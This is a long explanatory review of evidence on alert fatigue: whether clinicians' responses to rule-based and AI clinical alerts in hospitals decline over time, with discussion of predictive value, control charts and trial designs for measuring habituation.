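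Effective treatment can make both an alert's positive predictive value (PPV) and staff's response to it look lower than they are, as this invented example shows. Of 100 alerts, 30 are for patients who would go into shock without intervention. Staff act on 24 of those 30 (80%), and early treatment prevents shock in half of the 24. The other 12 go into shock, as do the 6 patients whom staff missed, so a PPV calculated from outcomes is 18% instead of 30%. If a true alert is defined as one followed by shock, staff appear to have responded to 12 of 18, or 67%. If treatment improves and prevents shock in three quarters of the patients who receive it, the apparent PPV drops to 12% and the apparent response rate to 50%, even though staff still act on 24 of the 30.

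The better treatment works, the worse both the model and the staff appear. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (2025) similarly concludes that if a model gets worse at telling high-risk from low-risk patients after a hospital starts using it, that may be a sign that the model is helping. TREWS has this problem too. According to *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (2022), TREWS estimates the chance of septic shock under standard care alone, but clinicians who see its alerts order antibiotics sooner, so the outcomes no longer show whether the estimate was accurate.

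Balcarcel and colleagues recommend measuring how consistently clinicians follow a model's recommendations and interpreting this alongside the model's accuracy. If compliance is high and positive predictive value (PPV) is falling, the system may be succeeding, because treatment can prevent the events it predicts. When compliance is low, treatment can't explain much of a fall in PPV, and drift or a change in patients is more likely. A hospital can also ask reviewers to judge each alert from the patient's condition at the time, without telling them what happened next, or keep some wards on silent alerts, which are recorded but not shown to clinicians.

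This apparent decline can become a real one. A nurse who learns from experience how often the alert is right sees the same outcomes as the auditor. When she responds quickly and keeps patients out of shock, those alerts seem to have been false, and she may start responding less often. Feedback on which patients probably benefited would be more accurate than a count of how many went into shock.

### Watching the rate month by month

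Compliance goes up and down by chance even when staff, patients and software stay the same. The usual tool for separating chance from change is the control chart, which Walter Shewhart developed for factories in the 1920s and Mohammed explains in *Statistical Process Control* (2024). Variation built into a stable process has a "common cause", and variation from outside it has a "special cause". The hospital plots its compliance each month around a centre line, the average, with limits three standard deviations above and below it. If the data follow a bell curve, a stable process puts only about 3 points in 1,000 outside those limits, according to the textbook chapter *Understanding SPC Charts*.

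The standard deviation of a percentage is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), where *p* is the average rate and *n* is the number of alerts in the month. If *p* is 52% and there are 200 alerts, it is √(0.52 × 0.48/200), or 3.53 points. The limits are three standard deviations (10.6 points) either side of the average, at about 41% and 63%.

A single month at 44% is within the limits and would not look unusual. If the true rate has dropped to 44% for good, about one month in five will fall below the lower limit by chance, so the hospital may detect the drop quickly or may wait half a year. On a ward with only 50 alerts a month, the lower limit is 31%, and about 3% of months at the new rate would fall below it.

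This is why people who use these charts also look for runs. *Statistical process control chart*, a guide from the Clinical Excellence Commission, the health agency of New South Wales, recommends treating seven points in a row on the same side of the average as a signal, or five in a row that all rise or all fall. If nothing has changed, a month is about as likely to be above the average as below it, so the chance that seven given months are all below it is 0.5⁷, or 0.8%. If the true rate has fallen to 44%, a ward with 200 alerts a month will be below the 52% average nearly every month, and about nine times in ten its first seven months will all be below it. In the ward with 50 alerts a month, a run of seven would take about 15 months on average.

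Control charts also take time to become useful. Mohammed says that a chart typically needs 20 to 25 points before its limits are reliable, which at one point a month is about two years, longer than many implementation periods. Weekly points accumulate faster, but each contains fewer alerts, so the limits are wider. Until there are enough points, a simple line around the median, without limits, works. The standard chart for percentages is also slow to detect a change. *Prospective monitoring of imaging guideline adherence by physicians in a surgical collaborative* simulated four kinds of chart for urology practices in Michigan and found that this one was the slowest. The quickest was a moving average that gives more weight to recent data.

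The formula above also assumes that alerts are independent of each other, which they aren't if one patient triggers 30 alerts and the same doctor dismisses them all. Monthly rates then vary more than the formula allows for, and the chart gives false alarms. *Closing the Fluid Gap*, a project on intravenous fluids in community hospitals, found too much variation of this kind in its data and switched to a Laney P′ chart, which adjusts the limits for it.

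*Impact of clinical decision support on controlled substance prescribing* (Seymour, Wally and colleagues, 2023) has the longest record of alert responses cited here. It followed alerts about risky opioid and sedative prescriptions for three and a half years in a large American health system. Most of the prescriptions came from outpatient clinics. Prescribers cancelled the prescription after 18.1% of alerts overall. This rate rose above its 2016 baseline at the beginning of 2017, stayed up until May 2018 and then returned to about where it had been. The system had added new tools in March and October 2017, but those dates don't match the changes in the rate. The researchers thought the likely cause was outside events, such as growing awareness of the opioid problem and training that the state required.

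A team that had started its chart in late 2017 would have seen a clear decline and might well have blamed alert fatigue. Seymour and colleagues concluded instead that fatigue was minimal. Their chart supports this for the period after 2016, but the first alert went live in stages during 2015, so any early drop would have come before the baseline began. The system also produced nearly 13,000 alerts a month. At that volume, the chart's ordinary limits are only about one percentage point from the average, so even a trivial change would count as a signal.

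### Separating exposure from everything else

A control chart can show when a change happened, but not whether the alert caused it. To establish that, a hospital would need to know how the same clinicians would have acted in the same month if they had never seen the alert, or were seeing it for the first time. In *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, Wang and Baiocchi (2026) express these comparisons as four quantities that a randomised trial can estimate.

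The share of deteriorating patients whom clinicians see within an hour can be measured with or without an alert, whereas compliance can be measured only when there is one. *Y*(past, now) is the average of this share across clinicians at a given time, where "past" and "now" are each 1 if the clinicians had the alert in that period and 0 if they didn't. In a hypothetical example, the share is 50% for clinicians who have never had the alert, *Y*(0, 0); 70% for those getting it for the first time, *Y*(0, 1); 60% for those who have had it all along, *Y*(1, 1); and 45% for those who had it for a long time and have just lost it, *Y*(1, 0).

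| Effect | Formula | Invented case |
|---|---|---|
| Global (τ) | *Y*(1,1) − *Y*(0,0) | 60 − 50 = +10 points |
| Immediate (δ) | *Y*(0,1) − *Y*(0,0) | 70 − 50 = +20 points |
| Habituation (Δ) | *Y*(1,1) − *Y*(0,1) | 60 − 70 = −10 points |
| Skilling (λ) | *Y*(1,0) − *Y*(0,0) | 45 − 50 = −5 points |

The global effect is the sum of the immediate effect and the habituation effect. Here the immediate effect is +20 and the habituation effect is −10, so the global effect is +10. An ordinary trial comparing clinicians who always have the alert with clinicians who never do would show the +10, but not that the benefit had halved. A negative skilling effect, or deskilling, means that clinicians do worse without the alert than if they had never had it.

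"Habituation" is broader here than in psychology. It covers any change that comes from earlier exposure, including positive changes and a nurse's correct conclusion that most alerts are false. If an alert does harm at first but helps later, clinicians are probably still learning to use it, and Wang and Baiocchi suggest realistic training before the alert goes live. If the benefit shrinks, as in the table, clinicians may be ignoring the alert or relying on it too much. The numbers alone don't show which, so Wang and Baiocchi recommend interviews.

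The framework also shows how much of a decline is due to exposure. The change in the global effect since the start equals the change in the immediate effect plus the habituation effect: τ*ₜ* − τ₁ = (δ*ₜ* − δ₁) + Δ*ₜ*. Suppose the alert's global effect was 25 points in its first month and is 10 now. Habituation accounts for 10 of the 15 points lost. The other 5 come from a fall in the immediate effect from 25 points to 20, which applies even to a clinician seeing the alert for the first time today. The ward may have fewer nurses, or its patients may have changed.

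A further step separates how often clinicians follow the alert from how much good it does when they follow it. At first exposure, suppose the alert changes what clinicians do for 25% of deteriorating patients and 80% of those changes get someone to the bedside in time, which gives the 20 points. The later 10 points could mean that the alert now changes their behaviour for only 12.5% of patients, with the same success. It could also mean that they still follow it for 25% but come more slowly, so only 40% of the changes succeed. Compliance has fallen in the former case and held steady in the latter, unless the hospital's protocol sets a time limit. (The calculation assumes that the alert never makes a clinician do the opposite of what it recommends.)

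Wang and Baiocchi propose a trial, which they call a stepped double wedge, to estimate all four effects. Some clinicians start using the alert at different times, and others stop. With three periods, the trial needs six groups, and clinicians are assigned to them at random.

| Group | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always | On | On | On |
| Never | Off | Off | Off |
| Starts in period 2 | Off | On | On |
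| Starts in period 3 | Off | Off | On |
| Stops in period 2 | On | Off | Off |
| Stops in period 3 | On | On | Off |

In period 3, the immediate effect is the difference between clinicians who have just started using the alert and those who never had it. The habituation effect is the difference between those who always had it and those who have just started. The skilling effect is the difference between those who have just stopped and those who never had it. All four groups are working in the same month, so season, staffing and patient mix affect them equally, which removes most of the false signs of decline described above.

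Few trials have looked for such changes. Wang and Baiocchi reviewed 274 trials of algorithm-assisted decisions from 2023 to mid-2026, 149 of them medical, and found that 51 (18.6%) examined whether the effect changed with repeated exposure or persisted after the assistance ended. The AI tool Elicit searched for and screened the trials, and one of the researchers then checked the data and corrected this item for 36 trials, so the count of 51 is approximate. Three quarters of the trials took place in a laboratory or used written cases. The median participant made 28 decisions. At the San Diego rate, one emergency nurse would take about 17 months to receive that many alerts, but on a busy ward it could take less than a month.

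The double wedge design needs at least two groups for every period, and by the last period only the "always" and "never" groups contribute to the global effect. A common alternative is to switch the alert on or off at random for each patient. Every clinician then sees about half the alerts, so fatigue builds up more slowly than in normal use and the trial overstates the benefit. In the researchers' model of alert fatigue, this bias is small, at most about 1.25 percentage points in a long trial with their strongest setting. The double wedge estimated the global effect more accurately than randomizing by patient only with more than about 5,800 clinicians, while the median trial in their review had 89. The stronger argument for the double wedge is that randomizing by patient provides no straightforward way to measure habituation.

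Two of its assumptions fit hospital wards poorly. The first is that the algorithm stays the same throughout, but hospitals adjust thresholds and retrain models, often because staff have complained. The second is that one clinician's exposure doesn't influence another's decisions, but nurses talk to each other about which alerts to take seriously, and a rapid response team that is with one nurse's patient can't be with another's. Wang and Baiocchi suggest assigning whole wards or hospitals instead of individuals, but six periods would then require at least 12 wards. With only 12, each group would contain a single ward, and the effect of the schedule couldn't be separated from differences between wards.

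The Korean trial of DeepCARS has part of this design because its hospitals start at different times. In the middle months, its investigators can compare a hospital that has just started using the alerts with one that has used them for half a year. Once the last hospital has started, they have no group without the alerts for comparison.

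## Did responses to older, rule-based alerts decline?

Responses to some older alerts declined slowly and only in part, while responses to others held steady for years. These alerts follow fixed rules, such as reminding a doctor when a patient over 65 has no flu vaccine on record. Researchers have tracked how doctors respond to them since the 1990s, and much of the worry that AI alerts will lose their effect over time comes from that work. Most of the studies took place in outpatient clinics, where a doctor who skips a reminder can usually deal with it at the next visit.

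In a 2006 review of drug safety alerts by van der Sijs and colleagues, which Ancker and colleagues cite, clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of alerts. These high rates don't show whether responses declined over time. A doctor who dismisses nine in ten alerts in her first week might still dismiss nine in ten a year later.

### Alerts that lost some of their effect

Embi and Leonard (2012), in *Evaluating alert fatigue over time to EHR-based clinical trial alerts*, followed 178 physicians for 36 weeks. An alert in an outpatient record system invited them to refer a patient to an ongoing clinical trial. Physicians responded to about half of the alerts at first. The response rate then fell by 2.7% with each time period and was still between 30% and 40% at the end.

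Ancker and colleagues give the length of a period as one week, which can't be right. If the response rate had lost 2.7% of its value every week, it would have dropped from 50% to 50% × 0.973³⁶, or about 19%, after 36 weeks, but physicians were still at 35%. Health Data Management's *Study: Clinical Trial Alerts in EHRs Have Limitations* and Fierce Healthcare's *EHR alerts help recruit patients for clinical trials* both give two weeks. That makes 18 periods and a final rate of 50% × 0.973¹⁸, or about 31%, which is fairly close to 35%. The decline was therefore about half as fast as the weekly figure suggests.

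It may not have been fatigue, either. Fierce Healthcare puts the total at 907 alerts, or about five per physician, one every seven weeks. Habituation to the alert itself seems unlikely at that rate. Referrals also fell faster than responses. According to Health Data Management, physicians referred a patient after about 33% of alerts at the start and 9% at the end, so the share of responses that led to a referral dropped from roughly two thirds to a quarter. Physicians who still answered were increasingly answering no. Perhaps they had already referred their suitable patients, or had learned which ones the trial would turn away. (With only about 50 alerts in each two-week period, the rate in any one period is also uncertain by some 13 points either way.)

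An older study is better designed to detect a decline because it kept a comparison group throughout. Demakis, Beauchamp and colleagues (2000), in *Improving residents' compliance with standards of ambulatory care*, randomised 275 doctors in training at the outpatient clinics of 12 Veterans Affairs medical centres. Only one group got computerised reminders about 13 standards of care. Over 17 months, doctors with reminders gave the recommended care at 17.9% of the visits where it was due, against 12.2% for the others. This advantage shrank as the study went on, even though the reminders stayed active.

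The Department of Veterans Affairs' *Computerized Reminders Boost Doctors' Compliance with Standards of Care* (2000) reports the researchers' suggestion that the gap shrank because competing demands in busy clinics led doctors to neglect the reminders. The reminders may also have led willing patients to be tested early on, so that the visits where care was still due increasingly involved patients who refused it or couldn't have it.

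### Too many alerts, or too long with the same one?

Ancker and colleagues tried to distinguish overload from habituation, which they call desensitisation. They used the records of 112 primary care clinicians at community health centres in and around New York City from 2010 to mid-2013. A typical clinician received over 4,000 reminders and about 1,000 drug alerts a year.

To test for overload, the researchers compared clinicians with each other. If overload lowers response, clinicians with more patients, sicker patients, more alerts per visit or more repeated alerts should accept fewer of them. To test for desensitisation, they tracked acceptance of six new reminders month by month from launch.

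Each additional reminder per visit was associated with a 30% lower likelihood that a clinician would accept a given reminder. A clinician who averaged five reminders per visit would therefore accept each one about half as often as a colleague who averaged three (0.70 × 0.70 = 0.49). Each five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient that year was associated with a further 10% reduction. Acceptance was not associated with workload, measured as visits per year, although a yearly total can't show whether a particular afternoon was hectic.

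The data on drug alerts were much less informative because clinicians accepted fewer than 1% of them, which left the rate almost no room to fall. A higher share of repeats was again associated with lower acceptance, but the association was no longer statistically significant after adjustment. The clearest difference was between professions, with nurse practitioners accepting 0.9% of drug alerts and physicians 0.2%.

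When clinicians overrode a reminder the first time, they overrode 87.9% of its repeats for the same patient, compared with 51.9% when they had accepted it the first time. This finding does not firmly support overload, because clinicians who receive many repeats may be overloaded or may have already answered the question. The same ambiguity complicates the Singapore study of catheter alerts.

Responses to only one of the six new reminders peaked early and then fell. That reminder was for flu vaccination in patients over 65, more of whom would have been vaccinated elsewhere by late in the season. Responses to two others rose slowly for six months and then declined slowly, and the remaining three showed no clear pattern. This is evidence against a general decline, but it doesn't rule out habituation. Monthly averages could hide a steep drop over a clinician's first few alerts. These clinicians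 were also used to thousands of similar reminders, so their habituation may have carried over to new ones from the start, as in the picture-sorting experiment by Vance and colleagues.

A single alert at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) ran long enough to show both a steady period and a decline in responses. Murad, Tsugawa and colleagues (2022) studied 55,649 outpatient visits to 418 physicians over 41 months in *Distinct components of alert fatigue in physicians' responses*. When a patient's questionnaire suggested at least mild depression, an alert appeared in the record without interrupting the physician. A response meant clicking any option in the alert, such as adding a diagnosis or confirming that treatment had begun.

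From September 2017 to January 2019, physicians responded to a steady 50% to 60% of the depression alerts each month. In June 2019, the average number of other alerts in the same visit doubled from 0.6 to 1.2. The response rate to the depression alert then fell over many months. The decline began before a major software upgrade in November 2019 and the pandemic closures of March 2020, so neither event started it.

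The number of non-medication alerts a physician had recently seen predicted the response better than the number competing for attention in the same visit. The rates below are adjusted for differences between physicians and between patients.

| Alerts seen in the past 90 days | Response to the depression alert |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 125 | 39.3% |
| 125 to 333 | 42.0% |
| 334 to 720 | 31.5% |
| More than 720 | 19.8% |

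By comparison, the response rate was 35.2% when no other alert appeared in the visit and 29.7% when three or more did. Competing alerts clearly affected the response rate only for physicians in the middle two rows of the table. Those in the bottom row ignored most depression alerts regardless of how many other alerts appeared.

Overload in its simplest form would have caused an immediate drop, but the decline was gradual. A slow decline after three months of accumulated exposure looks more like habituation spreading from one alert to similar ones, or like physicians learning that alerts in general are seldom useful. However, the researchers did not adjust for calendar date, so something else that changed after mid-2019 could have caused the apparent effect of exposure. Clicks are also an imperfect measure of care. Psychiatrists had an adjusted response rate of 7.8%, presumably because they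 were already treating the depression.

However, the 2006 review found no link across studies between the number of alerts and the share overridden, and Ancker and colleagues cite a later study by Bryant and colleagues with the same result. But a comparison across studies mixes hospitals whose alerts differ in quality as well as number, which could hide a real effect. Murad and colleagues' result changed little when they removed fixed differences between physicians, which is better evidence that volume matters. Removing bad alerts seems to help a little. In a children's hospital that Ancker and colleagues cite, pharmacists' override rate fell from 93% to 86% after the hospital retired irrelevant drug alerts, though this may be only because the worst alerts no longer counted towards the rate.

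### Alerts that kept working

Five family medicine clinics in the American Midwest began using a reminder system called ClinfoTracker in 2006, and it issued 988,149 reminders in six and a half years. Clinicians acted on 60.1% of them and recorded that they had discussed another 26.8%. The response rate rose after the launch and then stayed level. It also didn't fall at visits with more reminders.

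Most clinicians saw these reminders on a printed sheet rather than in a pop-up. The sheet was ready before the visit, and nobody had to fill it in. The doctors chose the reminders themselves at monthly meetings, where colleagues with high response rates received coffee mugs and later gift cards. The clinics eventually added a payment, worth about $12 per half-day clinic, for doctors who recorded that they had considered the reminders. "Action" was defined broadly and included noting that a patient had declined. The clinics therefore show that clinicians can keep responding for years while an organisation actively supports it, but not what would happen if the meetings and payments stopped.

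Most of the evidence from hospital wards concerns alerts about preventing blood clots. In *Sustained impact of electronic alerts on rate of prophylaxis against venous thromboembolism*, Beeler, Kucher and Blaser (2011) studied a medical ward in Zurich where an alert appeared six hours after admission if nobody had ordered preventive treatment. Before the alert was introduced, 43.4% of patients received preventive treatment. The rate was 66.7% while the alert was running and study staff were teaching the ward's doctors about it, and it rose to 73.6% after the teaching ended. On a surgical ward without the alert, the rate stayed near 90% throughout.

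Treatment rates can rise even while doctors ignore more alerts, because doctors who have learned to order the treatment on admission don't trigger them. To avoid this problem, another teaching hospital counted only patients whose doctor had received an alert. Doctors ordered appropriate treatment for 49.2% of the medical patients in this group in the first half of 2006 and 64.4% in the first half of 2007. The share of all patients who triggered an alert barely changed.

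*Electronic alerts, comparative practitioner metrics, and education improve thromboprophylaxis* (2018) reports a less encouraging result among medical inpatients at three American community hospitals. Appropriate treatment to prevent blood clots rose from 67% to 85% in a year of alerts, education and feedback on each doctor's performance, then fell to 77% the following year, when only the alerts continued. The timing suggests that ending the education and feedback mattered, though doctors could also have become less responsive to the alerts in their second year.

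The older system most like an AI deterioration alert is the digital early warning score. Wong, Bonnici and colleagues (2024), in *Effect of Digital Early Warning Scores on Hospital Vital Sign Observation*, studied wards in four Oxford hospitals as they switched in stages from paper charts to tablets that calculated the score and displayed the protocol's advice. Nurses were supposed to repeat the observations within an hour of a high score, but the median time was 128 minutes with paper and 131 minutes with the tablet. The researchers also tried to estimate whether the tablet's effect changed over time, but that model did not fit. The study therefore provides no trend, though it does show that compliance can be low without ever having declined.

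### How far this applies to AI alerts on wards

These studies offer little evidence that clinicians habituate to a particular alert. Responses to the UCLA alert held steady for well over a year, responses to most of the new reminders in New York showed no early fall, and treatment rose on the Zurich ward. The evidence is stronger, at least in outpatient clinics, that clinicians respond less when they see more alerts in total. It is unclear whether this happens because the alerts overload them or because they learn that alerts are rarely worth reading, since a system that sends more alerts usually sends more useless ones.

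Physicians' response to the depression alert at UCLA fell as other alerts multiplied, even though the alert was rare. The median physician saw it 72 times in 41 months, or fewer than twice a month. Clinicians could likewise respond less often to infrequent AI alerts, such as those from COMPOSER, when other departments add their own pop-ups, even if those AI alerts are accurate.

The older evidence is least useful for estimating how quickly nurses learn to distrust false predictions. A vaccine reminder is usually right that the record shows no vaccine, and its typical fault is arriving at a bad moment, whereas most alerts from a ward model are false. Response to AI alerts could therefore decline faster. Urgency should slow any decline, since a nurse can't leave a possible case of sepsis until the next appointment.

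The findings on repeated alerts probably transfer best to AI alerts. A patient whose score stays above the threshold for three days can trigger the same alert dozens of times unless the software suppresses the repeats, and the nurse learns nothing new from most of those alerts after the first visit to the bedside.

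## Do responses to AI alerts in hospitals decline?

Staff have mostly kept responding to AI alerts, at least over the five to nineteen months for which researchers have published trends. The clear declines were in two systems that sent no alerts and relied on staff to check them: a language-model adviser in an Israeli emergency department, where use fell by more than half in four weeks, and a wearable monitoring system on a Dutch medical ward, which didn't use AI. These results are encouraging for AI alerts, but the evidence is weaker than it first appears because several of the steady or rising response rates come from staff who had seen only a few alerts or from a group of hospitals that grew during the study.

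### An adviser that doctors stopped opening

According to Ynetnews' *A New Era of Emergency Medicine* (2026), SHAKED uses several large language models to analyse the data of every patient in the emergency departments of Rambam Health Care Campus in Haifa. It suggests diagnoses and treatments and picks out unusual cases. Doctors have to open it to see the advice.

*Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress* (Yesil, 2026) summarises a four-week trial of SHAKED published in *Nature Medicine*. The trial covered 1,138 patients in two parallel emergency units, only one of which had the tool. Use fell from 68% to 30% over the four weeks.

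Doctors also used SHAKED less as their shifts went on. The odds that a doctor opened it fell by 28% with each additional hour. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so a doctor who opens the tool for 68% of patients has odds of 0.68/0.32, or 2.1. If she started a shift at that rate, her odds after four hours would be multiplied by 0.72⁴, and she would open the tool for 36% of patients. After eight hours, she would open it for 13%.

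Yesil attributes the fall over the whole study to tiredness during shifts, but something else probably changed over the four weeks. An effect of hours on shift should reset when the doctor next comes to work. The fall from 68% to 30% cut the odds to about a fifth, which would take 4.9 hours if the odds fell by 28% for each hour on shift. For tiredness to explain the fall, doctors at the end of the study would have had to see their patients almost five hours later in the shift, on average, than doctors at the beginning.

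Bad advice is unlikely to explain the decline, since expert reviewers judged 99 of 100 sampled outputs clinically appropriate. But even good advice is of little use to doctors who already plan to do what it recommends. Patients stayed 4.9 hours on average in both units, and consultations were 9.4 minutes faster with SHAKED, a difference that could be due to chance. Doctors may have tried the tool while it was new, found that it saved them little time, and then used it only for the cases where it helped. The odds that they opened it were about three times as high for radiology consultations, which fits this explanation. If so, some of the decline might have been sensible, but it's hard to say how much because Yesil mentions no review of the cases in which doctors didn't open the tool.

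By July 2026 the hospital had been using SHAKED for six months. SHAKED's developers told Ynetnews that it had cut the time to admit patients by an hour and the wait for a specialist by 25 minutes, much larger gains than the trial found. Four weeks of data can't show whether use would have levelled off at 30%, recovered or kept falling.

### A routine that faded on one of two wards

The most detailed evidence of a decline on general wards concerns scheduled checks by nurses. *From perception to response* (Dong and Yang, 2026) reviewed 32 studies of wearable sensors for hospital patients outside intensive care. It noted that staff could use a system less consistently over time when they saw little added value in it or when support for it shrank. Its main example comes from a large teaching hospital in Zwolle, the Netherlands.

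In *Process Evaluation of a Wireless Wearable Continuous Vital Signs Monitoring Intervention*, Leenen, Rasing and colleagues (2023) followed an internal medicine ward and a surgical ward for six months each. Patients wore a chest patch that sent their heart rate and breathing rate to a monitoring program every five minutes. Nurses were supposed to check the trends twice a shift and write a report at the end. The researchers measured compliance as the share of shifts with a report for each monitored patient.

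They had left out alarms because nurses in their earlier studies had suffered from too many. Dong and Yang report that the sensors in one of those studies produced 972 alerts, of which 878 concerned technical problems. Reviewers judged only 33 to be true warnings about a patient.

On the internal medicine ward, nurses wrote 76% of the expected reports in the first two months, 57% in the next two and 48% in the last two. On the surgical ward, the figures were 76%, 74% and 71%, a decline that could be due to chance. The 48% is based on only 21 patients and is uncertain by about 12 points either way, but even 60% would be well below the initial 76%. The patients' other illnesses, their length of stay, the number of high scores and the share of faulty readings did not explain the change.

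Both wards used the same sensors and had the same training, so neither explains the difference between them. If habituation were the cause, the decline would have been steeper on the surgical ward, where nurses used the system more, but it was steeper on the medical ward. The study covered 4,428 monitored patient-shifts on the surgical ward, or about 62 per nurse, and 1,714 on the medical ward, or about 22 per nurse. Medical nurses had less practice with the system and also doubted it more. Early in the study they rated its appropriateness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 4.0 among surgical nurses.

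Nurses on the medical ward seem to have got less out of the trends than those on the surgical ward. The trends led to about 24 consultations with a doctor per 100 surgical patients and 13 per 100 medical patients, even though high scores were more common on the medical ward. Many medical patients probably had abnormal readings that their nurses already knew about. The heart rate data were also worse on the medical ward, where 37% of readings were unusable, compared with 23% on the surgical ward. One medical nurse had mostly seen stable patients whose trends looked the same shift after shift, and said that in such cases "actual use and usefulness fades a bit".

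Workload may have contributed. Nurses told interviewers that they forgot the checks on busy shifts. In the evening, each medical nurse had 12 patients and each surgical nurse had six. But compliance was no better at night, when the wards were quieter. One nurse said she did not check the trends at night because patients were supposed to be asleep and the ordinary rounds were enough.

For the first four weeks, the project manager coached nurses at the bedside three times a day on weekdays. After that, the teams got monthly feedback. Compliance on the medical ward dropped after the coaching stopped, but it barely changed on the surgical ward, which had lost the same coaching, so the end of coaching can't fully explain the drop. Coaching may matter more where nurses see little reason to keep complying on their own.

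Nurses don't always lose interest in wearable monitoring. *Remote Monitoring With a Reusable Device Upon Implementation on a Surgical Department* describes a surgical ward where acceptance grew and nursing workload fell during the study. At another Dutch hospital, van Noort, Becking-Verhaar and colleagues (2024) interviewed nurses and patients three years after a surgical unit introduced sensors, in *Three Years of Continuous Vital Signs Monitoring on the General Surgical Ward*. Opinions don't reliably predict compliance, though. In Zwolle, surgical nurses rated the system as less feasible in month six than in month three, but wrote nearly as many reports.

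### Sepsis alerts without a visible decline

COMPOSER has the clearest record of steady responses to an AI alert. Boussina and colleagues found that nurses' responses to its pop-up stayed consistent from December 2022, when it went live in two San Diego emergency departments, to April 2023.

A moderate decline, such as a lasting drop of five percentage points, could still have escaped notice. The two departments together had about 235 alerts a month, and nurses said they would notify a doctor immediately for about 55% of them. With that many alerts, chance alone would put most monthly figures between 49% and 61%, though a lasting drop of 20 points would have been obvious.

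Nurses don't seem to have chosen their answers at random. For an example 80-year-old man, the researchers' model predicted that he would get antibiotics 7.7 hours after triage if the nurse answered that she would notify a doctor, and 14.5 hours after if she answered that she suspected no infection. Patients whose nurses suspected no infection probably looked less ill, so the nurse's answer may not have caused the whole difference. But if nurses had been picking answers just to close the alert, the two times should have been about the same.

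The bigger problem is that each nurse saw few alerts, on average 1.65 a month, or about eight in the five months. The nurse in the earlier example learns from false alarms, starts with an estimate of 50% and stops going to the bedside when it drops below 15%. Eight alerts at a positive predictive value (PPV) of 11% would lower her estimate to about 33%, so she would respond to every alert throughout a five-month study and could still stop responding later.

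The TREWS study lasted much longer, but it doesn't report a trend. Henry and colleagues combined all the alerts from five hospitals between April 2018 and March 2020, so the 89% that clinicians evaluated is a single average. Follow-up ranged from 24 months at the first hospital to 11 at the last. A steady fall from 95% to 83% would give roughly the same average as a constant 89%. The researchers do write that clinicians confirmed sepsis at a nearly constant rate across time ranges, but they mean the hours between an alert and its evaluation. (The earlier ward trial of DeepCARS leaves the same gap, since its 48.4% is an average over a year.)

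Some comparisons between clinicians provide indirect evidence. When patients did have sepsis, clinicians who had recently evaluated a TREWS alert were 22% more likely than others to evaluate the next one within three hours. Habituation would produce the opposite pattern. However, clinicians who like a tool tend to have used it recently and to use it again, so this doesn't prove that practice helps. Clinicians were less likely to respond in time when their unit had had many alerts in the previous 24 hours, which is consistent with overload.

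Applying the 89% to wards is also risky because most patients had their first alert in the emergency department, where clinicians were 22% more likely to respond in time than those on inpatient units. Henry and colleagues had too few inpatient alerts to analyse medical and surgical staff separately.

### Alerts with a rising response

At 14 hospitals run by Ochsner Health, a group based in Louisiana, staff took some action after 8.7% of sepsis alerts in March 2022 and 12.2% in September, while the number of alerts per inpatient day fell. *Alert to Action* (Fixler, Oliaro and colleagues, 2023) describes how the alerts work. They pop up on non-critical wards when a model from Epic, which makes Ochsner's record system, puts a patient at high or very high risk of sepsis. Doctors and other prescribers see a prompt to start the sepsis protocol. Nurses answer three questions, about signs of infection,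 symptoms and organ function, and can start a protocol of their own if all three answers are yes.

The rise could have come from hospitals joining during the study. Only five of the 14 had the alerts on their wards when it began on 1 March, and the other nine started between mid-March and August. If the first five always acted on 8.7% of alerts and the other nine on 14.5%, for example, the combined rate would rise from 8.7% to 12.2% once the nine produced 60% of all alerts, without a change at any hospital. These figures are invented, but separate rates for the first five hospitals would show whether the rise came from the hospitals that joined, and Fixler and colleagues report only the combined rate. Data collection ended on 1 September, so the September average may come from a single day.

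The rising series may not cover only sepsis alerts. Elsewhere in the article, the researchers give an average of 8.4% to 12.1% for all pop-ups at Ochsner, nearly the same range as the series, and contrast it with 16.5% for the sepsis tool. If the series describes all pop-ups, it provides almost no evidence about the AI alert.

The 16.5% refers to 237 patients for whom the screener answered yes to all three questions. Staff started the sepsis protocol for 39 of them, and another 182 were already getting appropriate treatment. A hospital that reported only the 16.5% would make its nurses and doctors look careless, even though they had started the protocol or were already treating the patient in 93% of these cases.

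CHARTwatch provides better evidence of a rise in responses, and the longest trend cited here for an AI alert. It estimates the risk of death or transfer to intensive care for patients on the general medicine ward of St. Michael's Hospital in Toronto. In *From compute to care*, Pou-Prom, Murray and colleagues (2022) followed it from August 2020 to March 2022. When a patient became high risk, the system messaged the medical team and the charge nurse on their phones. It sent an average of 2.6 such alerts a day, for about 84 patients.

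The protocol called for vital signs every four hours after an alert, which a doctor has to order and a nurse has to take. The researchers measured compliance as the share of patients who had at least four sets of vital signs in the 24 hours after an alert, which is a little more lenient than the six sets the protocol implies. By this measure, weekly compliance averaged 65% from August to November 2020 and 74% from December 2021 to March 2022.

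The rise is probably real, though it could be as small as two points. With about 18 alerts a week, chance alone would give the weekly rate a standard deviation of about 11 points, which is what the team observed in both periods. Each period had about 17 weeks, so each average is uncertain by about five points either way.

It is less clear why compliance rose. Pou-Prom and colleagues think users became more familiar with the system. But the early months included a pilot in which only two of the seven medical teams had the alerts, and the nurses joined after the doctors, so some of the early shortfall may just reflect an incomplete launch. The researchers also give no rates for the year between the two periods, so compliance could have peaked in mid-2021 and already been falling by the second period. They don't show how often similar patients had four sets of vital signs before the alerts existed.

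Taking vital signs is only part of the expected response. In Unity Health Toronto's *CHARTWatch AI tool reduces risk of unanticipated death in hospitalized patients* (2024), the head of the hospital's general internal medicine division says that senior staff assess a high-risk patient right away. If a nurse took every measurement on time but the doctor came late, the compliance rate would not change.

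In *Clinical Artificial Intelligence Implementation in Routine Care*, Tian, Song and colleagues (2026) followed three AI tools at a 3,300-bed teaching hospital in Hebei Province, China, from August 2024 to January 2026. None of the tools sends ward alerts, so the study is not direct evidence of whether clinicians keep responding to such alerts. One tool collects a patient's history before an outpatient appointment, another supports meetings about cancer patients, and the third helps doctors adjust doses of the antidepressant duloxetine. The history tool spread from five departments to 53 specialties, and doctors used it in more than 27,000 patient encounters.

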